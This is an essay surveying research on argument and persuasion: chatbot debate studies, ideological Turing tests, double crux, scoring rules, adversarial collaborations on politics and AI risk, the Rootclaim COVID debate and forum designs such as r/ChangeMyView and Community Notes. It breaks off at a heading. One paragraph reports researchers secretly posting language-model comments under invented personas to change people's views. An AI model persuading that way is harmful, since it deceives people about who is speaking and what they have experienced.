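In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had them argue about postal voting, health policy, trade unions or oil and gas drilling. They asked 469 of them to argue with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the other 58 to write an essay alone.

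The researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against their own view, and the chatbot always argued the opposite side from the one they were assigned. With some people it opened with a phrase like "No offense, but..." and tried to win, and with others it opened with "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground. Some people could earn an extra £1. The chats typically took about 16 minutes.

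Zhu and colleagues found that people softened more after arguing for their own view than after arguing against it, the reverse of what they had expected. Right after the chat, the gap between how people rated those on their own side and those on the other had shrunk more among people who had argued for their own view. The difference was small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had argued for their own view would have softened more about 56% of the time. People who had argued for their own view also moved further towards the other side on the issue itself.

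After arguing for the opposite side, people felt they understood it less well if they had debated the chatbot than if they had written an essay alone. Among people who argued for their own side, the chatbot increased this feeling of understanding. This is probably because the chatbot was a fluent opponent. People who defended their own view had to read good arguments against it, while people who argued against their own view had to read good arguments for what they already believed. A collaborative tone helped those arguing the opposite side, though it only brought them closer to the others, and it made little difference to those arguing their own. The extra money did not change how people felt about their opponents.

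In Gamba and colleagues' debates, the students who pretended to hold the opposite view also faced a partner who defended their real view, yet their stance shifted more than that of students arguing their own side. Several differences between the two experiments might explain this. The students had 25 minutes to build their case before anybody contradicted them, their partner was another student rather than a chatbot, and they had to sound sincere to get the bonus. In the chatbot experiment, about 17% of the people told to argue against their own view did not do so, which probably made that task look less effective than it is.

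The softening did not last. When 350 people came back two weeks later, those who had argued for their own side rated the two sides about as far apart as they had at first. But the second session was about a different issue, so some warmth towards opponents on the first issue may have remained. People who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher at the second session on a questionnaire about how readily they see things from other people's point of view. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, and the comparison group of essay writers had only ten people.

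The chatbot was no better than the essay overall, though 58 essay writers are too few to be sure. It may have done harm on one measure, since arguing for one's own side against the chatbot lowered people's support for democratic norms compared with writing the essay. But 44% of answers were at the top of that scale beforehand, so scores had more room to fall than to rise.

### What a test of accuracy would need

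Neither experiment measured whether anyone could describe the other side's view correctly. The researchers asked people how warmly they felt toward the other side, what position they held and, in the chatbot study, how well they thought they understood the other side's view. After either exercise, a supporter of the closure could like the baker and still wrongly believe that he is worried about lorries.

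Two other studies come closer. For *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to write 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because..." or "I'm a Republican because...", regardless of their own party. They then tested whether readers could tell the real partisans from the pretenders. Both sides imitated the other convincingly. This suggests that people know their opponents better than online quarrels imply, but 100 words is a lenient test, because real partisans and pretenders can both fill them with slogans.

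The other study, a British one, is Brand, Brady and Stafford's *The ideological turing test* (2025), which recruited 1,200 people from opposite sides of three disputed topics to measure how accurately people represent their opponents' arguments. According to a summary, Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, the topics were Brexit, Covid vaccination and veganism, and between 54% and 71% of the attempts to argue as an opponent passed. People who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. The study can't show whether understanding opponents makes people respect them or respecting opponents makes people listen to them more.

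If these results hold, most people can state an opposing view when asked, and those who caricature it in a thread often do so because they are motivated to. Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters, for example, could list several arguments for the other side but were still biased towards their own. Teaching people what their opponents think would then achieve less than giving them a reason to state it fairly.

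A proper test of whether the norms improve accuracy would have to start with the people who hold the view. Researchers could first ask traders who oppose the closure to list and rank their reasons. They could then randomly assign supporters to restate a trader's view, build a steelman, debate as a trader or do nothing, and afterwards ask them all to write as a trader would. Other traders would judge these statements mixed in with real ones, without knowing who wrote which. The real statements would provide a baseline, since people often misjudge their own side. If traders reject a third of the real statements as fake, a supporter they reject equally often has passed.

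The researchers would also need to compare the content of each statement with the ranked reasons, because someone can pass by getting only the tone right. A skilled propagandist could do well at all of these stages, so the researchers would then have to give the supporters new evidence about the closure, some of it welcome and some not, and see whether they judged it more evenly than the group that had done nothing.

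## Finding the fact that would settle a dispute

A supporter of closing the main street may learn to state the baker's view so well that other traders take her for one of them, and still think he is wrong. She then needs a fact that would change her mind or his, and some way to check it.

### Looking for a shared crux

*Double crux* is a procedure for finding such a fact. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the workshop organisation that Galef co-founded, and Duncan Sabien (2017) explained it in *Double crux*. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for another claim, B, which one of them believes and the other doesn't. The person who believes A must be willing to give it up if B is false, and the person who rejects A must be willing to accept it if B is true. One of them will then change sides whether B turns out to be true or false.

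Sabien's example is whether pupils should wear school uniforms. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. This claim is still vague, but it is closer to something people could observe than a claim about what schools should do.

CFAR's handbook gives five steps. Here is how they might go for Dina, who wants a town forum to require real names, and Frank, who doesn't:

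1. *Find a disagreement.* They have one.
2. *Make it specific.* "Real names" could mean any name that looks plausible. They agree to discuss a rule under which members show a moderator an identity document and post under the name on it.
3. *Look for cruxes.* Each writes a list before seeing the other's. Dina thinks the rule would reduce abuse and make people more careful about facts. Frank thinks the worst offenders already use their own names, and that people with difficult employers would stop posting. Dina says she would drop the rule if it didn't reduce abuse. Frank says he could put up with losing a few members if it reduced abuse a lot.
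4. *Check that the crux is real.* They imagine that a year has passed and abuse has halved. Frank finds he would still worry about a nurse who writes about her hospital, so they agree that moderators could post on behalf of somebody like her. When Dina imagines that nothing has changed, she finds the rule easy to give up.
5. *Repeat.* If they can't check the claim they have found, they look for a more concrete one underneath it.

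Dina and Frank also need to agree on how large a fall in abuse would justify the rule. If Dina would keep it for any fall above 10%, and Frank would accept it only for a fall of at least half, a fall of 30% would change neither's mind. They would then have to ask why their thresholds differ. The reason may be that they expect different numbers of members to leave.

To test the claim, they could toss a coin for each of the forum's boards, apply the rule for three months to those that come up heads, and have people who can't see the names count the abusive posts on all the boards. The result could still mislead them if abusers moved to the other boards. Frank already has some indirect evidence. In Bor and Petersen's surveys, people who were hostile online tended to be hostile face to face too, where others often know who they are.

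Dina and Frank have both agreed to the procedure. CFAR also describes a weaker version in which only one person knows about it, and warns that an angry opponent will suspect a trap if you suggest discussing underlying reasons. It advises going first, by showing what would change your own mind, and asking what the other person sees that you don't.

### When there is no shared crux

Many beliefs don't depend on any single claim. CFAR describes a person with eight considerations, any five of which would be enough, so four would have to fail before the person changed their mind. Suppose Dina starts at even odds and has eight independent reasons that each favour her view by 1.5 to 1. She should be about 96% sure. If her opponent Frank completely refutes one of them, she should still be about 94% sure. He will probably think she is dogmatic, even though she has changed her confidence by the right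 amount. CFAR advises people in this position to admit that there is no single crux and carry on in whatever way seems best.

Values cause a different difficulty. If Frank believes that people have a right to speak anonymously, no count of abusive posts would change his mind. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about arguments over AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of a dispute into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Double crux deals with definitions in its second step and has people check facts and causes, but it has no test for moral premises. At best, Dina and Frank would quickly find that they disagree about a right and stop arguing about statistics. The same goes for a conflict of interest, such as the shopkeeper's over her deliveries.

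The method also requires people to reveal where their position is weakest. CFAR notes that in ordinary arguments people hide the structure of their beliefs so that attacks will miss. Dina risks little by naming a crux to Frank in private, but if she names it under the council's announcement, she tells hundreds of readers how to beat her. This helps explain why the disputes that a CFAR commenter called Dan listed as well suited to double crux are mostly between allies. They include where a startup's co-founders should put most of their effort, and whether a forum's posts should open with a note on how much work went into them.

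The evidence that double crux works is thin. CFAR's write-up includes its instructors' experience and a request for anecdotes from readers, but no measurements. A later version, Sabien's handbook chapter *Double Crux*, is labeled "Preliminary/tentative". One reader of the *Double Crux* post on Less Wrong suspected that the crux itself does little, and that people benefit mainly from having something to do other than win. A trial could settle that by comparing pairs who search for cruxes with pairs told only to cooperate.

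CFAR says the method requires people to believe that almost any well-defined question has a clear answer. In Fisher and colleagues' experiments, people told to cooperate became less inclined to think that their question had one right answer. Friendliness alone might therefore weaken this belief, while an agreement to count abusive posts should strengthen it.

### A price on overclaiming

Dina risks nothing by saying that real names are certain to reduce abuse, and saying so may please her allies. If she bet on the claim, she would lose money if she were wrong. Suppose she and Frank define success as a fall in abuse of at least 30% in three months, and she privately thinks this 80% likely while he thinks it 30% likely. If she stakes £55 against his £45, each of them expects to gain £25 on average, though they can't both be right. If she were certain, she should be willing to stake £99 to win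 £1, so if she hesitates, she has learned that she isn't certain.

A *scoring rule* does the same job without an opponent. It pays people according to the probability they state and what then happens. One such rule pays 1 minus the squared error, where the error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Someone who is 70% sure and says so will receive 0.91 if the claim is true and 0.51 if it is false, which averages 0.79. If they say 100%, they receive 1 or nothing, and the average is 0.70. In general, for a person whose real belief is *p* and who reports *r*,

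expected payment = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when the report equals the belief. The penalty for exaggerating is the square of the exaggeration, here 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

A scoring rule can look fair and still reward exaggeration. Suppose the score is the stated probability if the claim is true, and 1 minus that probability if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%. A pundit whose readers remember the bold predictions that came true and forget the rest is scored by something close to this rule.

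The squared rule barely penalizes small biases. Exaggerating by 10 points adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty. The rule also rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly, which doesn't help if they have already persuaded themselves. If Dina has talked herself from 70% up to 90%, she will report 90% in good faith. This may partly explain why raising the prize for accuracy tenfold barely changed the factual beliefs of Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters.

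Many disputes can't be settled by a bet. No future result will show whether anonymity is a right, or what would have happened to the main street if the council had left it open. Someone who bets that humanity will die out can't collect even if they are right. People can bet on a related question that will have an answer, such as next year's takings or a judge's decision, but that bet settles only the related question.

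People also value money differently, so a refusal to bet is weak evidence of how confident someone is. An unanswered challenge is even weaker evidence, because the challenger often controls the terms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, a group of Holocaust deniers once offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust had happened. An Auschwitz survivor who had seen his family led to the gas chambers claimed the prize, but had to sue to win it.

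### Opponents who design the study together

Scientists can also argue for decades without settling anything, because each camp runs its own experiments with measures that suit its theory. In an *adversarial collaboration*, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced, the opponents design a study together and agree beforehand that it is a fair test.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists who disagreed about who is slowest to change their mind. Some had argued that it was conservatives, some that it was people at both extremes, and some that the political sides are much alike. They listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigid thinking, rated each one separately, and threw out any that even one of them thought flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change a belief after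 seeing evidence.

They then tested pairs of political statements on about 2,000 Americans and kept balanced ones. For example, they paired the statement that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents with the statement that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the two main studies, a total of 6,181 participants rated how accurate a statement was, saw evidence for it and rated it again. A moderator who had not taken a side in print analysed the data.

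In the second study, liberals moved an average of 14.7 points out of a possible 100 towards the evidence, and conservatives moved 12.8. The gap was smaller across both studies. A randomly chosen liberal would have moved further than a randomly chosen conservative about 51% of the time. People with more extreme politics moved slightly less than moderates. This difference was largest on the far right for some measures and on the far left for economic attitudes.

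The opponents agreed on the size and direction of these effects, and jointly concluded that strong general claims about ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted. They did not agree on what the effects mean for their theories. They had deliberately left open how large a difference would count, so one camp can point out that the small gap keeps appearing in the same direction, and another can point out that it is close to zero. Agreeing on a threshold would have made the study more like a double crux and helped the opponents in the same way that agreeing on a number would help Dina and Frank. The study also covered only Americans in 2022.

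Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture more when those faces also belong to a minority where the viewers live. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe how the two groups used language models to lay out their competing claims and suggest experiments, then refined the designs themselves. People did overestimate more in that case, and the groups' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. The team didn't compare this approach with a collaboration without AI.

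Both cases come from people who already favour the method. Philip Tetlock, whose mock jurors reasoned better when they expected to justify a verdict, worked on both cases and the next one. The opponents had also volunteered to work with their critics, which someone arguing to win would probably refuse to do.

### Eight weeks on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar approach to study whether artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question nobody can test by experiment. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years. The institute summarised the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024).

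In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The other eleven were specialists concerned about the risk, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks the participants read, forecast, and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates most.

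| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Some severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

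Even the small change in the second row had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to the risk after GPT-4, a language model, came out that March.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would become less worried if it was no. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by an expected 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

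An illustration from the institute shows why a good question can do little to settle a dispute. A sceptic at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance of a certain discovery, which would raise their estimate to 3.4%. Without the discovery, their estimate would fall to 0.4%. The probability-weighted average of the two is 1%, as the conservation law requires. The discovery would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave it over 20 percentage points below that of somebody at 25%.

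The groups' best cruxes were also mostly different. The concerned wanted to know about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies or to see an AI seek power in a harmful way. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned started from what has happened to large animals when humans arrived.

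Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. What people wanted to believe might explain it, as might different priors, but the project couldn't separate the two. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be a sign of loyalty, but the institute thinks it more likely that people expect their peers to change their minds only for a good reason.

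The estimates describe what 22 people thought in spring 2023, before several years of rapid progress in AI. The project was later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The institute had also run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up showed that the tournament's superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated near-term progress, with the superforecasters giving a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that had occurred by then. That counts against their short-term forecasts, but the institute considers it an open question how much such a record should affect trust in anyone's forecast for 2100.

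### A hundred thousand dollars on the origin of COVID-19

The AI forecasters worked in private with no money at stake, whereas Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, offered public debates for money. Wilf founded Rootclaim, which applies Bayes' rule to public controversies. The blog post *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins* reports that Rootclaim's analysis gave an 89% probability that the virus behind COVID-19 had escaped by accident from laboratory research. Rootclaim invited anyone who disagreed with its conclusions to debate them, with each side depositing $100,000.

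Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted and argued that the virus had passed to humans from animals. For him the stake was a large part of his savings, while Wilf had sold a company for $169 million. The two sides agreed on two judges, one trained in microbiology and the other in applied mathematics, and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of three sessions, both sides spoke for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours. The judges gave separate verdicts in early 2024, both for Miller.

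The fullest account is on Astral Codex Ten, by Scott Alexander, who received $1,000 for holding the stakes. Alexander thought the two explanations were about equally likely before the debate, and afterwards put 90% on an animal origin. Wilf was not persuaded. By the end, Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a laboratory leak a higher probability than its old one had.

The questioning tested particular claims. Wilf's side cited 92 possible cases from before the outbreak at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, and Miller replied that investigators had followed up and rejected all of them. Miller tried to play down the coincidence that the pandemic began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory by pointing to laboratories in other Chinese cities. Alexander thought Miller lost that exchange because those other laboratories did much less work on coronaviruses.

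The debate also exposed something close to a crux, which was how strongly the early cluster of cases at the market favours an animal origin. Wilf said that if this evidence is weak, a laboratory leak clearly wins. Miller argued that about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked at the market, so a virus from a laboratory would have had about one chance in 10,000 of first appearing there. Wilf put that chance at 1% or more, because a crowded market could amplify an infection from anywhere, and thought that an outbreak from animals would have started at such a market less than 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of an animal origin is therefore at most about 3 on Wilf's figures, but could be in the thousands on Miller's.

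Finding the crux didn't end the dispute, because neither side could look the ratio up. Alexander compared calculations by the two debaters, the two judges, himself and another viewer, and found that they differed by 23 orders of magnitude. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, he accepted that Miller's most extreme odds had been trolling, which explains some of the spread. But the four people who hadn't debated still differed by a factor of 50, enough to move someone from 88% sure of one answer to 88% sure of the other.

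Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blamed the loss partly on this arithmetic. Rootclaim had kept its own figures moderate to allow for error, and Wilf thought that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides, they had in effect averaged those figures with the other side's extreme ones. The judges said they had relied mainly on ordinary reasoning and treated their calculations as a supplement.

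The debate settled who won the money but not where the virus came from. Two careful people with relevant training found Miller's case stronger after about 100 hours, and it's reasonable to give their judgment some weight. It would be stronger evidence if the sides had been evenly matched, but Wilf conceded that Miller had spent far more time on the subject and perhaps knew it better than anybody.

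The origin of COVID is still in dispute. WHO (2025) reported that its expert group thought the available evidence pointed towards animals but that every hypothesis had to stay open. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, published in February 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that there could be no certainty without more data. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that the two explanations were debated again at a Senate hearing in July 2026.

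WHO has asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, for details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and for information about work and safety at its laboratories. By June 2025 China had provided none of this. Wilf has offered to debate Miller again, and Miller has declined, but a second debate wouldn't produce these records.

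## Community rules, voting and feed ranking

Wilf and Miller agreed on judges, a timetable and a stake before they began arguing. Most people in an online forum have made no such agreement, so whoever runs it has to influence the argument in other ways. Moderators can hide some subjects, reward people who change their minds or alter what a vote means, and a platform can choose which posts people see. Most of these methods require somebody to judge what deserves attention, and that person may favor one side.

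### Keeping politics off the front page

In his 2007 post "Politics is the Mind-Killer", Yudkowsky advised only against needless political examples and called politics an important subject to reason about. According to *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, a January 2021 post on Less Wrong, many people remembered only the title, and some took it to mean that politics was bad, so the site ended up with a vague norm of avoiding the subject. One commenter added that the slogan was a polite substitute for telling someone they weren't ready to discuss politics. Because nobody had to say that directly, members paid less attention to who could discuss it well.

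Less Wrong allows political posts, but most of them are *personal blog posts*, which can be about almost anything but, unlike front-page posts, appear on the homepage only for readers who have chosen to see them. The moderators also sometimes hide heated comment threads from the homepage's list of recent discussions, so that newcomers don't see them first. In its comment guidelines, Less Wrong asks people to explain rather than persuade, and to be curious about what an opponent is thinking.

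The case for the limit is that a forum can quickly lose its balance. Suppose a few supporters of one party leave because they are tired of jokes about it. The remaining members feel freer to make such jokes, so more of the party's supporters leave, and people who mainly want a fight replace them. The forum loses the members most likely to notice the majority's mistakes. Mercier and Sperber present evidence that groups whose members already agree tend to become more extreme.

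A limit also needs exceptions, and these can cause resentment. During the pandemic Less Wrong kept most Covid news off the front page but let through weekly updates by Zvi Mowshowitz. Some of these insulted politicians or called for getting rid of the World Health Organization, and the moderators agreed that they broke the front-page guidelines. They made the exception because they thought members needed reliable information in an emergency, and one of them estimated that it would take Mowshowitz ten times the effort to write neutrally. A reader who welcomed other Covid posts was uncomfortable with rules for everybody "except the gold-star club members".

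One moderator suggested using votes instead of judgement. Every personal post would start with a penalty of 50 points, so only a post with about 75 points or more would reach everyone's homepage. This would treat all writers alike, but it would favour posts that please the majority.

### What people stop discussing in public

In 2025 several writers argued that avoiding politics had made their communities worse at understanding it. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, published in August on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It argues that people take politics less seriously when nobody discusses it in public, that research which depends on understanding politics doesn't get done, and that the movement poorly understands the American government, probably the most important actor for most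 of its causes. One example was the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, which surprised most members even though global health is one of their main concerns. In September 2024 a commenter had used available information to predict large cuts after an hour or two of research.

The post still recommends that most members stay nonpartisan, because a movement that looks partisan may lose influence with the other party. Commenters also objected that politics already attracts enormous amounts of money and attention, and that it isn't clear anyone could have prevented the aid cuts by knowing about them in advance. Another commenter suggested a quota to keep the number of posts from each side equal, so that if 80% of members support one party and 20% the other, the minority could post four times as often. Someone else asked what would happen as more subjects became partisan, since animal welfare, AI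 and global health might all eventually need quotas.

*What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach..."*, a January 2026 post on Less Wrong, describes a subtler cost. Members had moved their political conversations to private chats, where, according to the writer, the participants' views were more one-sided than on the public site. When they returned to the public site, they took for granted conclusions that other readers had never seen anyone argue for, and those readers wondered where the partisanship had come from.

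The post asked for a measure of whether the president's conduct was unusual that his supporters might also accept, such as a count of pardons or ignored court orders under every president. A commenter replied that the proposed questions mostly came from accusations against the current president, so the count would miss other kinds of abuse. Asking only who had lied under oath, for instance, would rank Bill Clinton as the most corrupt president, because he lied about an affair, and would miss the cabinet member who went to prison for taking bribes to lease out the navy's oil cheaply in the 1920s. The writer agreed. Other readers objected that a count based on press reports assumes that the press is neutral, which the president's supporters deny. The post drew these objections because it was public, which is some evidence for the writer's point.

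*The Only Option Left*, a September 2025 post, makes the broadest claim, that rationalists who avoided politics became predictably worse at reasoning about it. Its writer gives this a probability of about 60% and names evidence that would count against it, such as an audit showing that at least a fifth of Less Wrong's front-page posts from 2020 to 2024 made political forecasts and scored them. But that audit would test only whether members avoided politics, not whether avoiding it made them worse at reasoning about it. The post also scores seven political predictions that it attributes to other rationalists. Nobody had registered them beforehand, and the writer chose them after knowing the outcomes, a method that could make almost any group look foolish.

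No one seems to have compared how well people reason about politics on forums with and without such limits. The strongest argument for keeping some distance from politics comes from the experiments on self-persuasion, because members who start campaigning then have a side to argue for. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, posted in December 2025, the writer wants a political bloc to pursue goals that many members share, but thinks that the obvious ways of building one would destroy what is good about the community's intellectual life.

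### A badge for changing one's mind

Reddit's forum r/ChangeMyView allows political topics and tries to change what people gain from arguing. Someone posts a view they hold, gives their reasons and has to be open to changing it. Anyone who replies directly to the post has to challenge some part of the view or ask a question about it. When a reply changes somebody's mind, even slightly, that person awards it a *delta*, named after the Greek letter for change in mathematics, and explains what changed. A program counts the deltas and displays each member's total beside their name.

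In an ordinary thread, a person who concedes a point gives the other side something to quote. On r/ChangeMyView, concessions are the goal, and the person who concedes awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. However, people earn deltas for persuading others whether or not they are right. The rule that replies must challenge the view also makes the evidence one-sided, so somebody who posts a correct view will read many arguments against it and few in its favour.

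In April 2025 the moderators of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some were written as invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The comments won more than 100 deltas, which users award for changing their view, some possibly for made-up experiences.

Because people announce when they change their minds, the forum is useful to researchers. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, analysed 3,051 of its discussions, with about 293,000 comments. Language models labelled replies according to ten tactics, and the researchers calculated how each tactic related to winning a delta. A positive number means that deltas were more common when a reply used the tactic:

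| What the reply did | Coefficient | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded a point or offered a compromise | +0.86 | No |
| Showed empathy or built rapport | +0.39 | No |
| Cited authorities or expertise | +0.07 | Yes |
| Used emotional appeals, personal attacks or rhetorical questions | +0.02 | Yes |
| Used logic, data or analogies | −0.16 | No |
| Attacked the other person's assumptions or arguments | −0.37 | No |
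| Dodged the point or changed the subject | −0.48 | No |

The other three tactics, such as redefining terms, had small negative estimates that could be due to chance. These estimates come from a model that also includes a language model's forecast of whether the thread would end in a delta, so they are more reliable for the direction of each link than for its size. Freeborn and colleagues say in their summary that attacks on credibility also predicted less change, but they had no separate category for such attacks. They counted personal attacks as emotional appeals, which made no clear difference.

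A correlation across a set of threads can't show that conceding a point changed anyone's mind, so the table doesn't justify advising people to concede first and leave out the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people post with an open mind and 100 are already firm. The open-minded people write more reasonable posts, so 60% of them get a reply that concedes something, compared with 20% of the firm ones. Whatever the reply says, 30% of the open-minded people and 5% of the firm ones award a delta. Of the 80 people who received a concession, 19 award a delta, or about 24%. Of the 120 who did not, 16 do, or about 13%. People who received a concession are nearly twice as likely to award a delta, even though concessions have no effect in this example.

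The order of events could mislead in a similar way, because people often become more generous once an opponent starts to give ground. The labels are also uncertain. Freeborn and colleagues say that language models assigned them with limited human checking, and that the category for logic and evidence may include replies that merely mention evidence. The forecasts did slightly worse than a simple reference forecast, even after the researchers adjusted them. Finally, r/ChangeMyView attracts people who like to debate in good faith, and its moderators enforce the rules strictly, so the same tactics might work differently in the comments under a news story.

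### Varying the reply and keeping the person the same

Researchers have to assign a tactic at random to find out what effect it has. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) did this with 3,303 supporters of the main parties in the United States and Britain. Each participant wrote down their position on the political issue that mattered most to them, with their reasons. A language model then wrote a counterargument, and the participant replied.

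The researchers randomly varied four features of the counterargument: whether it used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful or disrespectful, whether it signaled a willingness to compromise, and whether its writer supported the participant's party, supported the other party, or mentioned no party. They counted a reply as high quality if it was respectful, made no partisan attack, and either clearly linked a position to a reason or showed a willingness to compromise.

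Respect raised the chance of a high-quality reply by 9 percentage points, evidence by 6 and a willingness to compromise by 5. A writer who mentioned no party raised it by 4 or 5 points, even compared with a writer from the participant's own party. Combining all four good features raised the estimated chance from 24% to 47%. The 148 people who received exactly the worst combination gave high-quality replies 29% of the time, compared with 47% for the 151 who received the best.

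People tended to answer evidence with reasons and rudeness with rudeness. Evidence helped about as much in a disrespectful message as in a respectful one, so a commenter can still improve the replies in a hostile thread by giving reasons. Evidence and respect also made participants say they were more open to other views on the issue.

None of the four features affected participants' positions on the issue or how certain they were. About half the participants clicked a link to learn more, whichever message they received. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues point out that people had chosen the issues they cared about most, where views are hardest to change. Everyone received some kind of counterargument, so the experiment compares ways of arguing and can't show that arguing has no effect. It also covered only one exchange.

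This result qualifies the finding from r/ChangeMyView without contradicting it, because a general offer to compromise is different from admitting that a particular point is right, and people who post there have already agreed that they might be wrong. But if manner alone changed minds, it should have made some difference in an experiment of this size. The quality measure also does not capture whether a reply's reasons were true or whether the participant accepted a sound objection.

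### One vote for quality, another for agreement

Most sites let readers vote a comment up or down and show the highest-scoring comments first. Readers tend to vote for what they agree with, which pushes good arguments from the minority down the page. Since 2022 Less Wrong has had two votes on comments, one for whether a comment is worth reading and another for whether the voter agrees with it. Only the first vote affects the order of comments and the author's *karma*, a running score of the votes they have received.

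Suppose 100 readers vote on the baker's comment that only two of his five suppliers can deliver before nine. Seventy support the closure and thirty oppose it. With a single vote, the supporters vote the comment down, the opponents vote it up, and it sinks to −40. With separate votes for quality and agreement, all 70 supporters can record their disagreement while 40 of them also mark the comment as worth reading. If the other 30 supporters vote it down for quality and all the opponents vote it up on both, it scores +40 for quality and −40 for agreement. The comment appears near the top, and readers can also see that most voters disagree with it.

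If the 70 supporters vote it down on both scales, the comment sinks just as before. So two votes help people who want to be fair, and show them that the site treats disagreement and poor quality as different things, but do little about people who don't want to be fair. Even sincere voters will probably underrate arguments they disagree with, as Edwards and Smith's students did. Less Wrong also gives more weight to the votes of members with more karma. Long-standing members may well be better judges, but their tastes then help determine who gains influence next. No published experiment seems to have tested whether two votes lead people to concede more or read more fairly.

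### Notes that both camps find helpful

Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), is designed to correct for partisan voting. It began as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A note appears publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. X publishes the method, and Meta began using a similar system in 2025.

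The method treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's broad appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A program estimates these quantities from everyone's past ratings, with no data on which party anyone supports. If a rater and a note have similar viewpoints, the last term accounts for the high rating, so that rating doesn't count towards the note's broad appeal. X shows a note when its broad appeal is high enough.

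In a simplified example, 80 raters support the closure of Mill Street and 20 oppose it. Someone has posted that accidents fell by half when the street closed. Note A says that the post's critics are paid by car dealers, and Note B says that the figure covers three streets, not one.

| | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | Share of all raters | Average of the two camps |
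|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 74% | 50% |
| Note B | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 65% | 65% |

Note A wins a simple count of raters because the supporters outnumber the opponents, but Note B wins if each camp counts equally. The supporters don't have to be fair for this to work, because the program gives less weight to support that could be predicted from a rater's viewpoint.

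The weakness is that either camp can block a note. If the supporters all rated Note B unhelpful because it embarrassed them, its average across the camps would fall from 65% to about 33%, and it probably wouldn't appear, even though it is true. Most notes that volunteers write never appear. Both camps can also agree on a note that is wrong.

The notes seem to limit the spread of the posts they correct. Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and colleagues reported in 2025 that once a note appeared, a post received about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than similar posts without one. But notes often appear after most of a post's audience has seen it. They also mainly correct misleading claims, so they can stop a camp from using a false claim without making its members any readier to accept a true one from the other side.

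### Changing what the feed shows

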